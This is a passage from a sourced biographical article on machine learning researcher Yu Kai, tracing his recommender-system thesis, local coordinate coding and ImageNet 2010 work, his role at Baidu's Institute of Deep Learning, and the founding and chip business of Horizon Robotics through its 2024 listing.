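# Yu Kai: from machine learning research in Munich to Baidu and Horizon Robotics

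## Doctorate in Munich and research at Siemens and NEC, to 2012

Yu Kai (余凯) is a Chinese machine learning researcher and the founder, chairman and chief executive of Horizon Robotics, which makes processors and software for assisted driving. His research papers appear under the name Kai Yu. He received his doctorate in Munich in 2004 and worked there for Siemens. In 2006 he joined the American research laboratory of the Japanese company NEC. He moved to the Chinese search company Baidu in 2012 and left in 2015 to start Horizon, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2024.

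A machine learning program makes its predictions from features, which are numerical descriptions of an image, a text or a user. Until about 2012, researchers in image recognition mostly designed these by hand. For example, a researcher would decide to measure the directions of edges in a photograph, write code to do so, and leave only the last step, from features to prediction, to learning. Deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, learns the features from data as well. Yu's thesis and the image recognition work he became known for both come from the earlier period, and both are largely about extracting more useful information from hand-designed features.

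### The thesis: guessing what a user will like

Yu studied electronic engineering at Nanjing University, earning a bachelor's degree in 1998 and a master's in 2000. He then joined a doctoral programme that Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU) ran jointly with the neural computing department of Siemens. His supervisors were Hans-Peter Kriegel at the university and Volker Tresp at Siemens. He submitted his thesis, *Statistical Learning Approaches to Information Filtering*, on 4 May 2004 and took the oral examination on 20 July. In his acknowledgements, Yu credits Tresp with introducing him to statistical machine learning and playing the greatest part in his intellectual development.

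Information filtering means predicting which films, articles or pictures a person will like from the few opinions that person has already given. The two standard methods were content-based filtering and collaborative filtering. Content-based filtering compares the features of a new item with those of items the user liked before, and it fails when the features have little to do with taste. Yu gives the example of jokes, whose word counts don't show whether they are funny. Collaborative filtering ignores features and uses the ratings of other people with similar tastes, so it can't make predictions about a new item that nobody has rated. Yu worked on each method in turn and then combined them.

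His collaborative method stores the ratings of past users. Once a new user has rated a few films, the program computes the probability that they share each stored user's tastes. It then predicts their rating for an unseen film by averaging the stored ratings, weighted by those probabilities. Older systems used correlation coefficients as weights in a similar way. The program can also use the probabilities to pick out the 50 films a new user has most likely seen and ask about the ten whose answers would most reduce its uncertainty. It can also use them to shrink its database, by keeping profiles that are typical of the whole collection but unlike those already kept.

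Yu tested the method on EachMovie, a collection of ratings by 72,916 people of 1,628 films on a scale from zero to five. He built the model from 5,000 users and tested it on 5,000 others, leaving five of each person's ratings visible and hiding the rest. The predictions were off by 1.008 points on average, against 1.150 for the older correlation method, an improvement of about 12%. Keeping only 1,000 of the 5,000 stored profiles left the error at 1.008. With all but one of a person's ratings visible, the gap narrowed to 0.966 against 0.996, so the method mainly helped new users. The improvement was also small when the program recommended five films, with users liking 71.5% of its choices, against 70.3% for the correlation method. This last comparison should be treated with some caution because Yu prints exactly the same figures for a second data set, of jokes, which can only be a copying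 error.

The content-based part of the thesis deals with the features themselves. A painting in a database may come with colour measurements, a category and a short text, which together mix continuous numbers, categories and yes/no attributes. Yu generalised principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing many correlated measurements into a few, to handle all of these types at once. His version returns a short list of continuous numbers that an ordinary learning program can use. He tried it on a recommender system for paintings.

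The hybrid method is the most ambitious of the three. Each user i has a separate model, θᵢ, that uses an item's features to predict the probability that the user likes it. A purely content-based system trains θᵢ only on user i's ratings, which are usually too few. Yu's hierarchical Bayesian model adds a second level by drawing every θᵢ from a common distribution, which the program estimates from all users' ratings. A new user's model therefore starts from this distribution, and the program adjusts it using the user's own ratings.

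The common distribution needs a flexible shape, because tastes do not follow a bell curve. Yu's choice was a Dirichlet process, which Yu, Tresp and Yu (2004), in *A Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Information Filtering*, explain with a story about clubs (the second Yu is Shipeng Yu, of LMU). People arrive one at a time and each joins a single club. After n arrivals, the next person founds a new club with probability τ/(τ + n), and otherwise follows somebody who is already there. A large τ means that tastes are mostly private and a small one that they are mostly shared. After some approximations the prediction for a new user comes down to a weighted average:

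p(like) = w₀ · p(like, by the user's own model) + Σ wᵢ · p(like, by user i's model)

The weight wᵢ is large when user i's model fits the newcomer's ratings well. The weight w₀ grows with τ. As τ goes to infinity, only the first term remains, and the method becomes plain content-based filtering. At τ = 0, the method uses only the other users' models. This is collaborative filtering, except that these models are content-based, so the method can also predict ratings for items that nobody has rated.

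For a simulation, Yu and his co-authors sorted 4,533 paintings into 58 categories, mostly by artist, and invented 1,000 users. When each user liked one category, many users had identical tastes and the best value of τ was zero. With two categories each, it was 6,000. With three, tastes hardly ever coincided, the best value was 500,000, and the hybrid did only slightly better than content-based filtering. They also ran a survey in which 190 people rated an average of 89 of 642 paintings each. Given ten liked and ten disliked paintings from each person, the hybrids predicted the remaining ratings better than either pure method, and content-based filtering came last. Yu and his colleagues attributed this to the features, 491 measurements of colour and texture that turned out to be poor indicators of what people enjoy in a painting. The hybrid compensated for these weak features by using other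 people's ratings.

### Siemens, NEC and Stanford

By July 2004, when the clubs paper appeared at a conference, Yu gave Siemens Corporate Technology in Munich as his address. He was a senior research scientist there, in the department that had co-sponsored his doctorate. He then worked at NEC Laboratories America from 2006 to 2012, according to *The Youth Council (Honorary)*, a biographical page from Future Forum, a Chinese science organisation. These dates suggest that he spent about two years at Siemens.

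Yu's biographies give his NEC title as either head of the Media Analytics Department or, on the Future Forum page, "director of the media laboratory". The first is better because it names an actual department within the laboratory, and the second is probably a loose translation of the same job. The Future Forum page is also imprecise about his Nanjing degrees, dating both to 1998. It is more specific about Stanford University, where in 2011 Yu was an adjunct member of the computer science faculty and taught a graduate class.

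### Local coordinate coding

At NEC Yu turned to recognising objects in photographs. The difficulty is easy to state. A photograph enters the program as a long list of numbers, x, and the program needs a function f(x) that returns, say, a score for "this is a trolleybus". Linear models, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, train quickly even on huge collections, but the function wanted is almost never linear in x. Curved functions are flexible enough, yet the number of examples needed to pin one down can grow exponentially with the length of the list. Yu and Zhang (2009), in *High Dimensional Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, start from the fact that real data rarely fill the space available to them. The list may have thousands of entries while the photographs lie close to a curved surface, a manifold, with far fewer independent directions. (Tong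 Zhang was at Rutgers University.) Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of reference points, called anchors, spread over the data. This needs no labels, so any pile of photographs will do.
2. Describe each x as a mix of anchors. Anchor v gets a weight γᵥ(x), the weights add up to one, and the mix γ(x) = Σ γᵥ(x)v should land close to x. The program picks the weights that make the gap between x and the mix small, with a penalty on each weight that grows with the square of the anchor's distance from x. Far-off anchors therefore end up with a weight of zero or nearly so.
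3. Fit a linear model to the weights, on labelled examples, in place of the original numbers.

The curvature of the problem has all gone into the second step, and the third is as cheap as linear learning always is. The justification is a bound on how far the mixed values can stray from the true one:

|f(x) − Σ γᵥ(x) f(v)| ≤ α‖x − γ(x)‖ + β Σ |γᵥ(x)| ‖v − γ(x)‖¹⁺ᵖ

Here α limits how steep f is, β limits how sharply it bends, and p is 1 for functions with a well-behaved second derivative. The first term on the right measures how far the mix is from x. The second sums the distances of the anchors in use, each raised to the power 1 + p and multiplied by the size of that anchor's weight.

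It holds because, near the point γ(x), f(v) equals f(γ(x)) plus a linear term and a remainder. In a weighted sum of these values, with weights that add up to one, the linear terms cancel because the same weighted sum of the anchors is exactly γ(x). The result differs from f(γ(x)) only by the weighted remainders, which shrink with the square of the distance when p is 1.

For example, the function f(x) = x² has a true value of 0.09 at x = 0.3. With anchors at 0 and 1, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the mixed value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. With anchors at 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 0.5 each, and the mixed value is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.10. Both pairs reconstruct x exactly, so the first term of the bound is zero and the difference in error comes entirely from the anchors' distance from x. For this function β is 1, and the second term is 0.21 for the far pair and 0.01 for the near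 pair, equal to the actual errors. Vector quantisation, a common older method, replaces each point with its single nearest anchor. Since 0.2 and 0.4 are equally near to x, it would give either 0.04 or 0.16.

Yu and Zhang also prove that the number of anchors needed for a given accuracy depends on the number of independent directions in the manifold, not on the length of the list. The number of anchors still grows exponentially with the number of directions, so the method helps only when there are fewer directions than entries in the list.

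Sparse coding, the closest rival, also describes a point with a few anchors but does not take their distance into account. In *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009) compared it with local coordinate coding on an artificial surface shaped like a Swiss roll, using 128 anchors, 50,000 unlabelled points and only 500 labelled ones. When both methods learned their anchors from the data, the typical error was 4.661 for sparse coding and 0.201 for local coordinate coding. Averaging the nearest labelled points did better still, at 0.109, but after the researchers added 253 dimensions of random noise, its error was 1.170, compared with 0.669 for local coordinate coding. A rolled-up sheet is close to an ideal case for the theory, since anchors on the next layer of the roll are nearby but have the wrong values. Sparse coding also did well on photographs of handwritten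 digits.

### Two contests, and the network that overtook the method

The 2009 paper mentions in passing that image classification with local coordinate coding had "recently achieved state-of-the-art performance" in PASCAL VOC 2009, an annual object-recognition contest. According to PASCAL VOC's *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage*, that year's contest had 20 object classes and 7,054 images for training and validation. As Everingham, Eslami and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, the classification task consisted of 20 separate yes/no questions, such as whether a picture contains a car. The organisers scored each by average precision rather than error rate, so a program scored higher if it ranked the pictures with cars above those without. Elfiky (2009), in *VOC PASCAL Challenge 2009. Honorable mention*, records second place for a rival team,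 with the best result in two of the 20 classes. Neither that record nor the NEC paper names the winner, but both are consistent with the NEC team having come first.

The evidence for 2010 is much firmer. ImageNet (2010) held its first challenge as a "taster competition" alongside PASCAL VOC, with 1,000 categories to PASCAL's 20, and named NEC-UIUC the winner. Six of the team's twelve members, including Yu, were from NEC, five were from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and one, Zhang, was from Rutgers. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and a result counted as an error only if all five were wrong. In ImageNet's results table, the team's best entry has an error rate of 28.2%, and the runner-up, from the Xerox research centre in Europe, has 33.6%.

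Lin, Lv and colleagues (2010) describe the method in the team's slides, *ImageNet classification*. The program covered each photograph with a grid of small patches and computed hand-designed descriptors for every patch, chiefly the directions of edges and the pattern of lighter and darker neighbours around each pixel. It then coded the descriptors using both local coordinate coding and a related method that Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2010) had introduced in *Image Classification using Super-Vector Coding of Local Image Descriptors*. The program pooled the codes over regions of the picture into one vector of between 80,000 and 260,000 numbers, which 1,000 linear classifiers, one per category, used to classify the picture.

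Much of the achievement was engineering. Sparse coding would have taken about ten minutes per photograph. The team cut local coordinate coding to about two seconds by finding the nearest anchors first and fitting weights only to those. At that rate, the 1.2 million training photographs would still have taken 28 days, or twice that with the largest set of anchors, so the team ran the job as about 100 parallel processes and finished within a day. Training the classifiers took two days on the local coordinate codes and seven on the others.

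The contribution of local coordinate coding to the win is harder to determine. The team's entry with a single type of coding had an error rate of 34.6%, slightly worse than the Xerox entry. According to the slides, the best single method was about 65% correct and the combination of six feature sets was 71.8% correct, so the team needed the combination to win. The win was also not Yu's alone. The Beckman Institute (2010), the Illinois centre where part of the team worked, credits its own researcher Tom Huang with leading the team. Yu's documented role is as first author of the theory behind one of the two codings, co-author of the other, and member of the NEC group that supplied half of the team.

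The program's accuracy also varied widely between categories. It got odometers right 99.3% of the time and China trees 14.0% of the time, and most of its worst categories were kinds of tree. Lin and colleagues concluded by calling for more data and better features.

In the 2012 contest, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that learned its own features from raw pixel values, without hand-designed descriptors. Its error rate was 16.4% using only the supplied training data and 15.3% with extra photographs, according to the results from ImageNet (2012). The next team, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2% with a method much like NEC's: hand-designed descriptors, a coding step and linear classifiers. The Toronto group also trained a network on the 2010 contest's data and beat all earlier results there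 by a wide margin, so the change of contest does not explain the gap.

The network had 60 million adjustable parameters. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning that they slid small filters across the image, and its last three were fully connected. It trained for about a week on two graphics processors. Training used errors on labelled photographs to adjust every layer, whereas in the NEC system such errors could adjust only the linear classifiers at the end. The NEC system's anchors had been computed without labels, and people had fixed its descriptors in advance.

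In 2009 Yu and Zhang had counted this separation as an advantage. They argued that learning the coding without labels protects against overfitting and makes the method more robust than approaches such as neural networks, which fit a nonlinear function directly to labelled data. That view was reasonable when labelled examples were scarce, but it no longer held for image recognition once researchers had 1.2 million labelled photographs, graphics processors fast enough to use them, and dropout, a new technique that reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Yu, who had left NEC, joined Baidu in April 2012, some months before the Toronto result.

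## Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning, 2012 to 2015

Baidu is China's dominant search company, and by 2012 its users were moving from desktop computers to phones. The shift caught the company unprepared, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). On a phone it is often easier to speak a query or photograph something than to type. A search engine that matches written words can do little with a recording or a picture, so Baidu needed software that could interpret both. Deep learning seemed suitable because it improves with large numbers of examples, which a search company collects from its users every day.

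Yu said in *Horizon Robotics*, a podcast by the investment firm Baillie Gifford, that a headhunter called him in Silicon Valley around 2011, looking for someone to lead Baidu's new multimedia team. As Yu understood it, Baidu's founder and chief executive, Robin Li, wanted to use machine learning on the company's data to improve its search results, at a time when Chinese internet companies had almost no machine learning teams. *Kai Yu's Home Page* lists his first title as deputy engineering director, managing the multimedia department, which covered speech, images, video and music. Baidu therefore hired him to improve its products, before it set up the research institute.

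### Voice search and advertising

Yu opened a lab in Beijing in July 2012. Four months later Baidu began using deep learning for voice search, and speech recognition errors fell by a quarter, as MIT Technology Review reported.

A speech recogniser of that period worked in three steps:

1. It cut the recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second and described each slice with a few dozen numbers, such as the loudness at different pitches.
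2. An acoustic model estimated how well each slice fitted each of several thousand fragments of speech sounds.
3. The program combined these estimates with a language model, which holds the probability that one word follows another, and returned the most likely sentence. If a sound fitted "si" (four) slightly better than "shi" (ten), the surrounding words could still tip the result towards "shi".

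Older acoustic models represented each fragment of sound as a blend of bell curves. Companies that adopted deep learning for speech around 2012 generally replaced these models with a neural network of several layers, and could leave the rest of the system unchanged. The network took a slice of the recording together with its neighbours and estimated the probability of every fragment at once. Baidu probably did the same, which would help explain how a new lab got a product into use in four months.

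A reduction of a quarter would, for example, take a system from 20 errors per 100 words to 15. MIT Technology Review gives no starting rate, so the figure can't be used to compare Baidu's system with Google's. A similar change cut errors in reading printed text from photographs by almost a third. Haifeng Wang, the Baidu vice-president in charge of machine translation, said this made the company's translation app much better at reading things like restaurant menus.

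The evidence for image search is weaker. Baidu's app could find pictures with the same subject as a user's photograph, such as a church or a football team, whereas a simpler program would match colours. At conferences, Yu liked to show a slide comparing Baidu's and Google's results for a picture of a dog with a bow on its head. Baidu had found similar pictures, while Google had returned mostly photographs of scantily clad women. MIT Technology Review called such comparisons cherry-picked.

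Advertising mattered more to the company's income. Each time a search engine that charges per click shows an advertisement, it earns, on average, the price of a click multiplied by the probability of a click. An advertisement at 2 yuan per click with a 1% chance of being clicked brings in 0.02 yuan each time it appears, and one at 1 yuan with a 3% chance brings in 0.03. Predicting clicks more accurately therefore raises revenue from the same number of searches. Yu's team built very large models to do this, and Li told investors in April 2014 that the technology had helped lift first-quarter revenue and profit.

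Yu remembers winning Li over much earlier. About six months after joining, he showed Li some demonstrations. Li then emailed the entire company, saying that deep learning would change everything about its business and that every technical team and product manager should learn it. In Yu's retelling, the email ended with the advice to "talk to Kai".

### The auction for Hinton's company

Yu also tried to hire the researchers whose network had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. In lecture slides from the Sichuan University library, Hu Lin (胡琳, 2025) describes Yu as the first to recognise the breakthrough and act on it quickly. In October 2012 Yu contacted Geoffrey Hinton and promised $1 million in research funding. In November Hinton answered that several companies were interested and that he would sell his team by auction.

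Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had set up a company, DNNresearch, to sell it. It had no products and no employees besides the three of them. Years later, in a conversation with Google's Jeff Dean, Hinton explained that companies pay about ten times as much for an acquisition as they would in salaries, according to TeamDay's summary, *Hinton & Jeff Dean*.

The auction took place in December 2012 in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, during the annual machine learning conference then called NIPS. Four bidders, none of whom knew who the others were, sent their bids by email. After bidding opened, each new bid had to arrive within an hour and beat the last by at least $1 million. Coinlive's *2012 180 days that changed the destiny of mankind*, a translated essay and a weaker source, names the bidders as Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and Baidu and gives an opening price of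 $12 million.

When the bidding reached $44 million, only Google and Baidu were left, and the sellers stopped the auction and chose Google. Baidu had not dropped out, so the price doesn't show the most it would have paid. The University of Toronto announced the sale on 12 March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). Hu gives Google's final price as $50 million, but The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) gives $44 million, which is more likely to be right because it matches the bid at which the auction ended. Yu's $1 million offer seems to have helped start the auction.

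### Who headed the institute

Baidu announced its Institute of Deep Learning (IDL) in 2013, soon after the auction. The lab in Beijing was already half a year old by then, so the timing is only weak evidence that losing Hinton encouraged the company to build its own team.

Robin Li was the formal head of IDL. In a speech reported in Huanqiu's (环球网) *李彦宏:百度牵头组建深度学习国家队 向女排学习* (2017), he said he had taken the post because his name would attract experts, not because he understood deep learning especially well. Yu (余凯) was the executive deputy head (常务副院长), which in Chinese institutions usually means the person who runs the place from day to day. Huanqiu's *成立硅谷实验室 百度向谷歌"大脑"全面宣战* (May 2014) gives him that title, as does the author's note to his 2016 article on the Go program AlphaGo. His English biographies are less precise. Future Forum's *The Trend of AI* (2016) describes him as IDL's "founder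 and Head". He can reasonably claim to have founded IDL, since it grew out of his department, but Li held the post of head.

Li's reputation, or his money, did attract people. Baidu's Silicon Valley office opened in 2011 with two employees, who mainly recruited. After IDL's creation it grew to 28 and attracted Xu Wei, a senior scientist from Facebook, and Ren Wu, who had been chief software architect for heterogeneous systems at the chipmaker AMD. In January 2014 Baidu also advertised nine posts worldwide for AI researchers under 30, with salaries starting at one million yuan a year. But Yong Liu, who worked for Baidu in Silicon Valley until January 2014, told MIT Technology Review that all of the 30 or so senior engineers and scientists at its lab there were Chinese, which he thought defeated the purpose of having a lab in California.

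The most prominent recruit was Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had helped set up Google Brain, Google's deep learning project. On 16 May 2014 Baidu appointed him chief scientist and put him in charge of Baidu Research, which had three labs. One was a new AI lab in Silicon Valley under Adam Coates, formerly a researcher in Ng's Stanford group. The other two were in Beijing: a lab for large-scale data analysis, and a deep learning lab directed by Yu. Yu was a friend of Ng's and had urged him to join. Huanqiu gives at least as much credit for recruiting him to Wang Jing, a senior vice-president who had been searching worldwide for someone to lead Baidu's AI work since IDL was created.

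Before Ng arrived, Li oversaw IDL directly, while vice-presidents ran Baidu's other divisions. Ng's arrival placed Yu's lab in an organisation under Ng, who reported to Wang, so on paper, at least, two people now stood between the lab and Li. Yu also became deputy head of Baidu Research, according to the note to his 2016 article. A later Future Forum biography gives his title as "executive president", which is hard to reconcile with Ng's role.

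### Self-driving cars and PaddlePaddle

Yu's biographies credit him with starting Baidu's self-driving car project and its software platform PaddlePaddle, both of which later became large parts of the company's AI business. The evidence is much better for the self-driving car project.

According to Yu, he started the driving project in 2013. He remembers a test car with a boot full of computers and tangled cables, which could drive for about 30 minutes before it had to stop and let the equipment cool down. Press reports fit this account. By August 2014 MIT Technology Review could mention in passing that Baidu had begun work on self-driving cars, and Ma and Ouynag (2016), in *Ex Baidu deep learning chief sees future in AI*, describe Yu as having been in charge of the business until he left in 2015, just before Baidu started a road test. (Yu's own car had evidently been on the road before that,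 so they presumably mean a later and more public test.)

Wang Jing, the senior vice-president to whom Ng reported, led the work after Yu. Efrati, in *How Baidu Is Leading China's Self-Driving Car Push*, interviewed him as head of the self-driving unit and Baidu's top executive in the field. This fits the biography at IT World Canada, which says Yu launched a project that "later became" the unit. The biography also calls the project the first of its kind in China, which is wrong unless it means the first at a company, because a car from China's National University of Defense Technology had driven itself from Changsha to Wuhan in 2011.

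PaddlePaddle is a software platform for building and training neural networks. "Paddle" is short for "parallel distributed deep learning". Baidu's 2013 notice for a demonstration at NIPS listed a "parallel distributed deep learning platform" among IDL's ongoing work, so the platform originated at Yu's institute during his time there.

The parallel platform was meant to shorten training. Even in 2014, a new speech recognition model could take a week or more to train. A parallel platform divides the work among machines. In the simplest arrangement, each of eight machines gets an eighth of the examples and calculates how the network's parameters should change to fit them. The platform averages the eight sets of changes, and every machine continues from the updated network. Training is less than eight times as fast because the machines have to exchange millions of numbers each round. Baidu already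 trained its speech and image systems on clusters of graphics processors in Beijing, and Yu recalls that the company was one of the chipmaker Nvidia's biggest customers for deep learning.

Whether Yu "established and led" PaddlePaddle, as the later Future Forum biography says, is less clear. Xu Wei, the recruit from Facebook, is usually credited with leading its development. Yu's 2016 biography lists projects he launched at Baidu, including self-driving cars, a head-mounted computer called BaiduEye and a bicycle called DuBike, but it doesn't mention PaddlePaddle, which Baidu released to outside developers only that year. Yu ran the institute where the platform began, and he probably approved and staffed the project. The claim that he did more rests on the Future Forum biography, which was written after PaddlePaddle had become well known.

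### The awards and the claim to be first

Yu's teams won the Baidu Highest Achievement Award, the company's top internal prize, three times. His 2016 biography says the awards were for "voice search, computer vision, online advertising, and web search", but does not date them. Some support comes from Huanqiu, which reported in May 2014 that projects by IDL's Silicon Valley recruits, including Xu and Wu, had won Baidu's annual internal prize, probably the same one. The areas also match the products in which Baidu had reported gains from deep learning. However, the awards went to teams, and a company's prize to its own staff is better evidence of what its managers valued than of scientific merit.

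The IT World Canada biography calls IDL "the very first and most renowned AI lab in China industry", but it was not literally the first. Microsoft had opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia, which worked on speech, vision and language. Kai-Fu Lee founded it, and according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Kai-Fu Lee*, it trained many of China's AI leaders, including executives at Baidu. The claim is still questionable if restricted to Chinese-owned companies, because the telecommunications company Huawei opened Noah's Ark Lab, for machine learning and data mining, in Hong Kong in 2012.

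Yu told Baillie Gifford, more narrowly, that IDL was China's first deep learning lab. This is plausible for industry. Baidu had deep learning in a product by November 2012, and IDL was unusual in being named for the technique when most companies had barely heard of it. In 2014, Huanqiu called IDL only the first deep learning institute in Baidu's history.

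## Horizon Robotics from its founding to the Hong Kong listing, 2015 to 2024

Yu left Baidu in mid-2015. According to the World Economic Forum's *Yu Kai*, an official biography, he stayed until June, while Gasgoo's *Baidu IDL scientist Xu Wei joins Horizon Robotics as chief scientist* dates his resignation to May. Both could be right if he resigned in May and left in June.

In *Firm on the brink of harnessing a robot brain* (Song, September 2015), Yu said he wanted to help create more intelligent products and that Horizon aimed to be the Intel of the robotic age. He expected vehicles, home appliances and toys to become robots, each needing a chip that could perceive its surroundings. Appliances and toys would come first. In a June 2015 founding statement, included in Horizon Robotics' company history *Journey Together*, he compared the plan to "Wintel", the pairing of Microsoft's Windows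 with Intel's processors that ran most personal computers.

He later gave two further reasons. In a 2019 interview with Gloria Ai, Yu complained that Chinese AI companies were building their house on someone else's foundation, and that a chip without software was only a stone. Ai presents this as his main motive. Years later he told Baillie Gifford that he had first proposed dedicated hardware to Baidu's executives, after seeing computers overheat in the company's test car. They thought hardware paid back too slowly. That objection is plausible for a search company, but this is only Yu's account, given to an investor in Horizon. It also makes cars a larger part of the original plan than they were in the 2015 interview.

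Yu's co-founders were Huang Chang and Tao Feiwen. According to Horizon Robotics' *Global Offering*, the prospectus for its 2024 listing, they set up a first subsidiary in Shenzhen on 2 July 2015 and the parent company, in the Cayman Islands, on 21 July. After early share transfers, Yu owned about 50% of the company, Huang 11% and Tao 4%. Xu Wei, who had worked on PaddlePaddle at Baidu, later joined as chief scientist of Horizon's general AI laboratory.

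### A processor designed around its software

At Horizon, Yu bet on designing the processor and the neural networks together and on putting the processor in the device instead of a data centre.

The second part is easy to justify for a car. At 108 km/h a car travels 30 metres a second, so it would move three metres while waiting a tenth of a second for an answer from a data centre, and in a tunnel the answer might not come. The case for household goods was more speculative. Yu told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2017) about an air conditioner that would set the temperature according to who was in the room and what they were doing. He thought smart homes had failed to catch on since 1999 because homes lacked connections and devices lacked processors that could do such work locally.

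In March 2016, Horizon launched the Brain Processing Unit (BPU), its first chip design specialized for neural networks. An ordinary processor must run programs whose next step may depend on the result of the last one, and it uses much of its circuitry to manage this. A neural network mostly repeats one step, multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a running total, in an order known in advance. Engineers can therefore fill a chip with simple units for that step and arrange its memory to keep them supplied with data.

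The usual measure of such a chip is TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. At an illustrative clock speed of 1 GHz, or a billion cycles a second, a rating of 4 TOPS means:

4,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 4,000 operations per cycle = 2,000 multiply-and-add steps per cycle

The chip reaches this peak only if all 2,000 units have numbers to work on in every cycle. If each weight took up one byte and were used only once per fetch, the chip would need to read 2,000 bytes per cycle, or 2,000 gigabytes a second. Horizon's Journey 2, a 4-TOPS chip, can read about 12.8 gigabytes a second from its main memory, so it would have to use each weight about 156 times per fetch to run at its peak. Convolutional layers make this fairly easy because they apply each filter's weights across the whole image. Other layers reuse their weights less,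 which leaves many of the units idle.

Designing the chip and the networks together lets the hardware engineers plan the memory around the networks they expect, and lets the software engineers choose networks that suit the chip. Yu argued that it also saves time. He said that conventional chipmakers finish the hardware and then wait for another company to write the software, so a new car chip can take five to ten years to reach millions of vehicles. The risk is that networks change after the chip's design is fixed. Horizon's chips up to Journey 3 mainly ran convolutional networks, and the company had to adapt later chips to transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

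Horizon's own figures show that TOPS is only loosely related to useful work. Journey 3, rated at 5 TOPS, processes 174 camera frames a second, and Journey 5, rated at 128, processes 1,283. Journey 5's rating is about 26 times as high, but it processes only about seven times as many frames. The comparison is rough, since Horizon tested Journey 3 with standard networks from that chip's launch year, and newer networks tend to need more calculation per frame.

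How well a car drives also depends on its cameras, the training of its networks and the software that decides when to brake or change lanes, so processing more frames does not necessarily make it drive better. The distance a car covers before the driver has to take over is a more direct measure. Horizon Robotics reports 200 km in average traffic for Horizon Pilot, its highway navigate on autopilot (NOA) system, against an industry range of 50 to 250 km. NOA follows a planned route while the driver remains responsible. The distance will vary with the roads and with how readily the driver intervenes.

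### From cameras to cars

In December 2017 Horizon launched two lines of processors, Journey for cars and Sunrise for cameras and other devices. Yu had told The Innovator that summer that the company was working on cars, smart homes and smart cities, with smart cameras as the main product for cities and shops. He compared them with the many expensive cameras that Amazon Go, a shop without checkouts, used to follow its customers, and thought Horizon's processor could cut the cost of such a system by a factor of 100. By early 2019 Horizon's technology was in use in city management, security and retail, according to Ai, who doesn't mention toys or home appliances.

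Horizon's business outside the car industry remained small. In 2021, the first year covered by the prospectus, it brought in RMB56.6 million, or 12.1% of revenue. Its sales rose to RMB104.5 million in 2022 and fell to RMB81.2 million in 2023, when they made up only 5.2% of revenue. These sales also earned very little, with a gross margin of about 4% in 2021, compared with about 80% for sales within the car industry.

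Horizon turned to cars gradually. It showed a prototype for assisted driving in January 2017, and that year Yu was already calling road safety the immediate demand. He argued that foreign systems did not suit China, where drivers change lanes very often and pedestrians appear even on highways. He also thought that "Level 3" cars, which let the driver look away in some conditions, were about five years off in China, but no mass-produced car there had reached Level 3 by October 2024. The forecast still gave Horizon a reason to sell assisted driving first, and carmakers began to buy it in quantity after Journey 2 entered mass production in June 2020.

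| Processor | Launch | Peak TOPS | Power | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey (first generation) | 2017 | – | – | Early assisted driving systems |
| Journey 2 | 2019 | 4 | 2 W | Emergency braking, lane keeping |
| Journey 3 | 2020 | 5 | 2.5 W | The same, and some highway NOA |
| Journey 5 | 2021 | 128 | 30 W | Highway NOA |
| Journey 6 range | 2024 | 10 to 560 | Under 50 W for the largest | From emergency braking to city NOA |

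The table gives launch dates, and the chips were used in cars later. Journey 5 came out in July 2021 and reached its first mass-produced car, the Li Auto L8, in September 2022. There was no Journey 4. The Journey 6 range was for both cheap and expensive cars. Its most powerful version was meant for Horizon SuperDrive (HSD), the company's system for city streets and highways, which was still in testing at the time of the listing. HSD's planned sensors were 11 cameras, three radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The basic system, Horizon Mono, can work with a single front camera.

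Horizon had shipped a million Journey processors by December 2021 and five million by March 2024. According to the consultancy CIC, whose data Horizon uses, the company ranked fourth in the Chinese market for assisted and automated driving systems in the first half of 2024, with 15.4% of installations. Carmakers had chosen its products for more than 285 models. This count overstates the business somewhat, because choosing a supplier does not commit a carmaker to buying any particular quantity, and the carmaker may cancel the model.

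The products were also cheap. In 2023 Horizon sold each processor with its software for an average of RMB239, and these sales brought in RMB506 million. Licences and engineering services brought in RMB964 million, at about twice the gross margin. Yu had called Horizon a "software solution more than chip company" in 2017. Its 2023 revenue matched that description, although nearly two-thirds of the licence and service income came from one new customer, the joint venture with Volkswagen.

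### Investors and Volkswagen

Horizon spent RMB2.37 billion on research and development in 2023, about one and a half times its revenue, and depended on investors to cover the difference. It raised US$2.36 billion in 11 share issues between 2015 and 2023. The first two, in autumn 2015, brought in about US$15 million. The largest, which began in October 2020, brought in US$1.57 billion and valued the company at US$5.07 billion. Shareholders included the investment firms Hillhouse, HongShan and 5Y Capital, the chipmaker Intel, the battery maker CATL, and the carmakers SAIC and BYD. BYD also put Horizon's products in its cars, and SAIC was among the company's five largest customers during the period covered by the prospectus.

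Volkswagen approached Horizon in January 2022 because it wanted to develop assisted driving for its Chinese cars faster. In November the two companies agreed on a joint venture, a share purchase and a loan, and they completed the deal in late 2023.

The joint venture, CARIZON, develops driving software and systems, at first mainly for cars that Volkswagen sells in China. Volkswagen owns 60% and Horizon 40%. The partners committed RMB6.76 billion in capital. Horizon's share was RMB2.70 billion, half of which it had paid by June 2024. Each partner nominates two of the four directors. Major decisions, such as the annual budget and large loans, need the agreement of all directors present, which gives Horizon a veto. Volkswagen has the final say on other matters, originally through the chairman's casting vote and, under a planned change, through its majority shareholding.

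For the share purchase, Volkswagen's software company CARIAD paid US$200 million in December 2023 for 269.7 million shares, or about 2.3% of Horizon.

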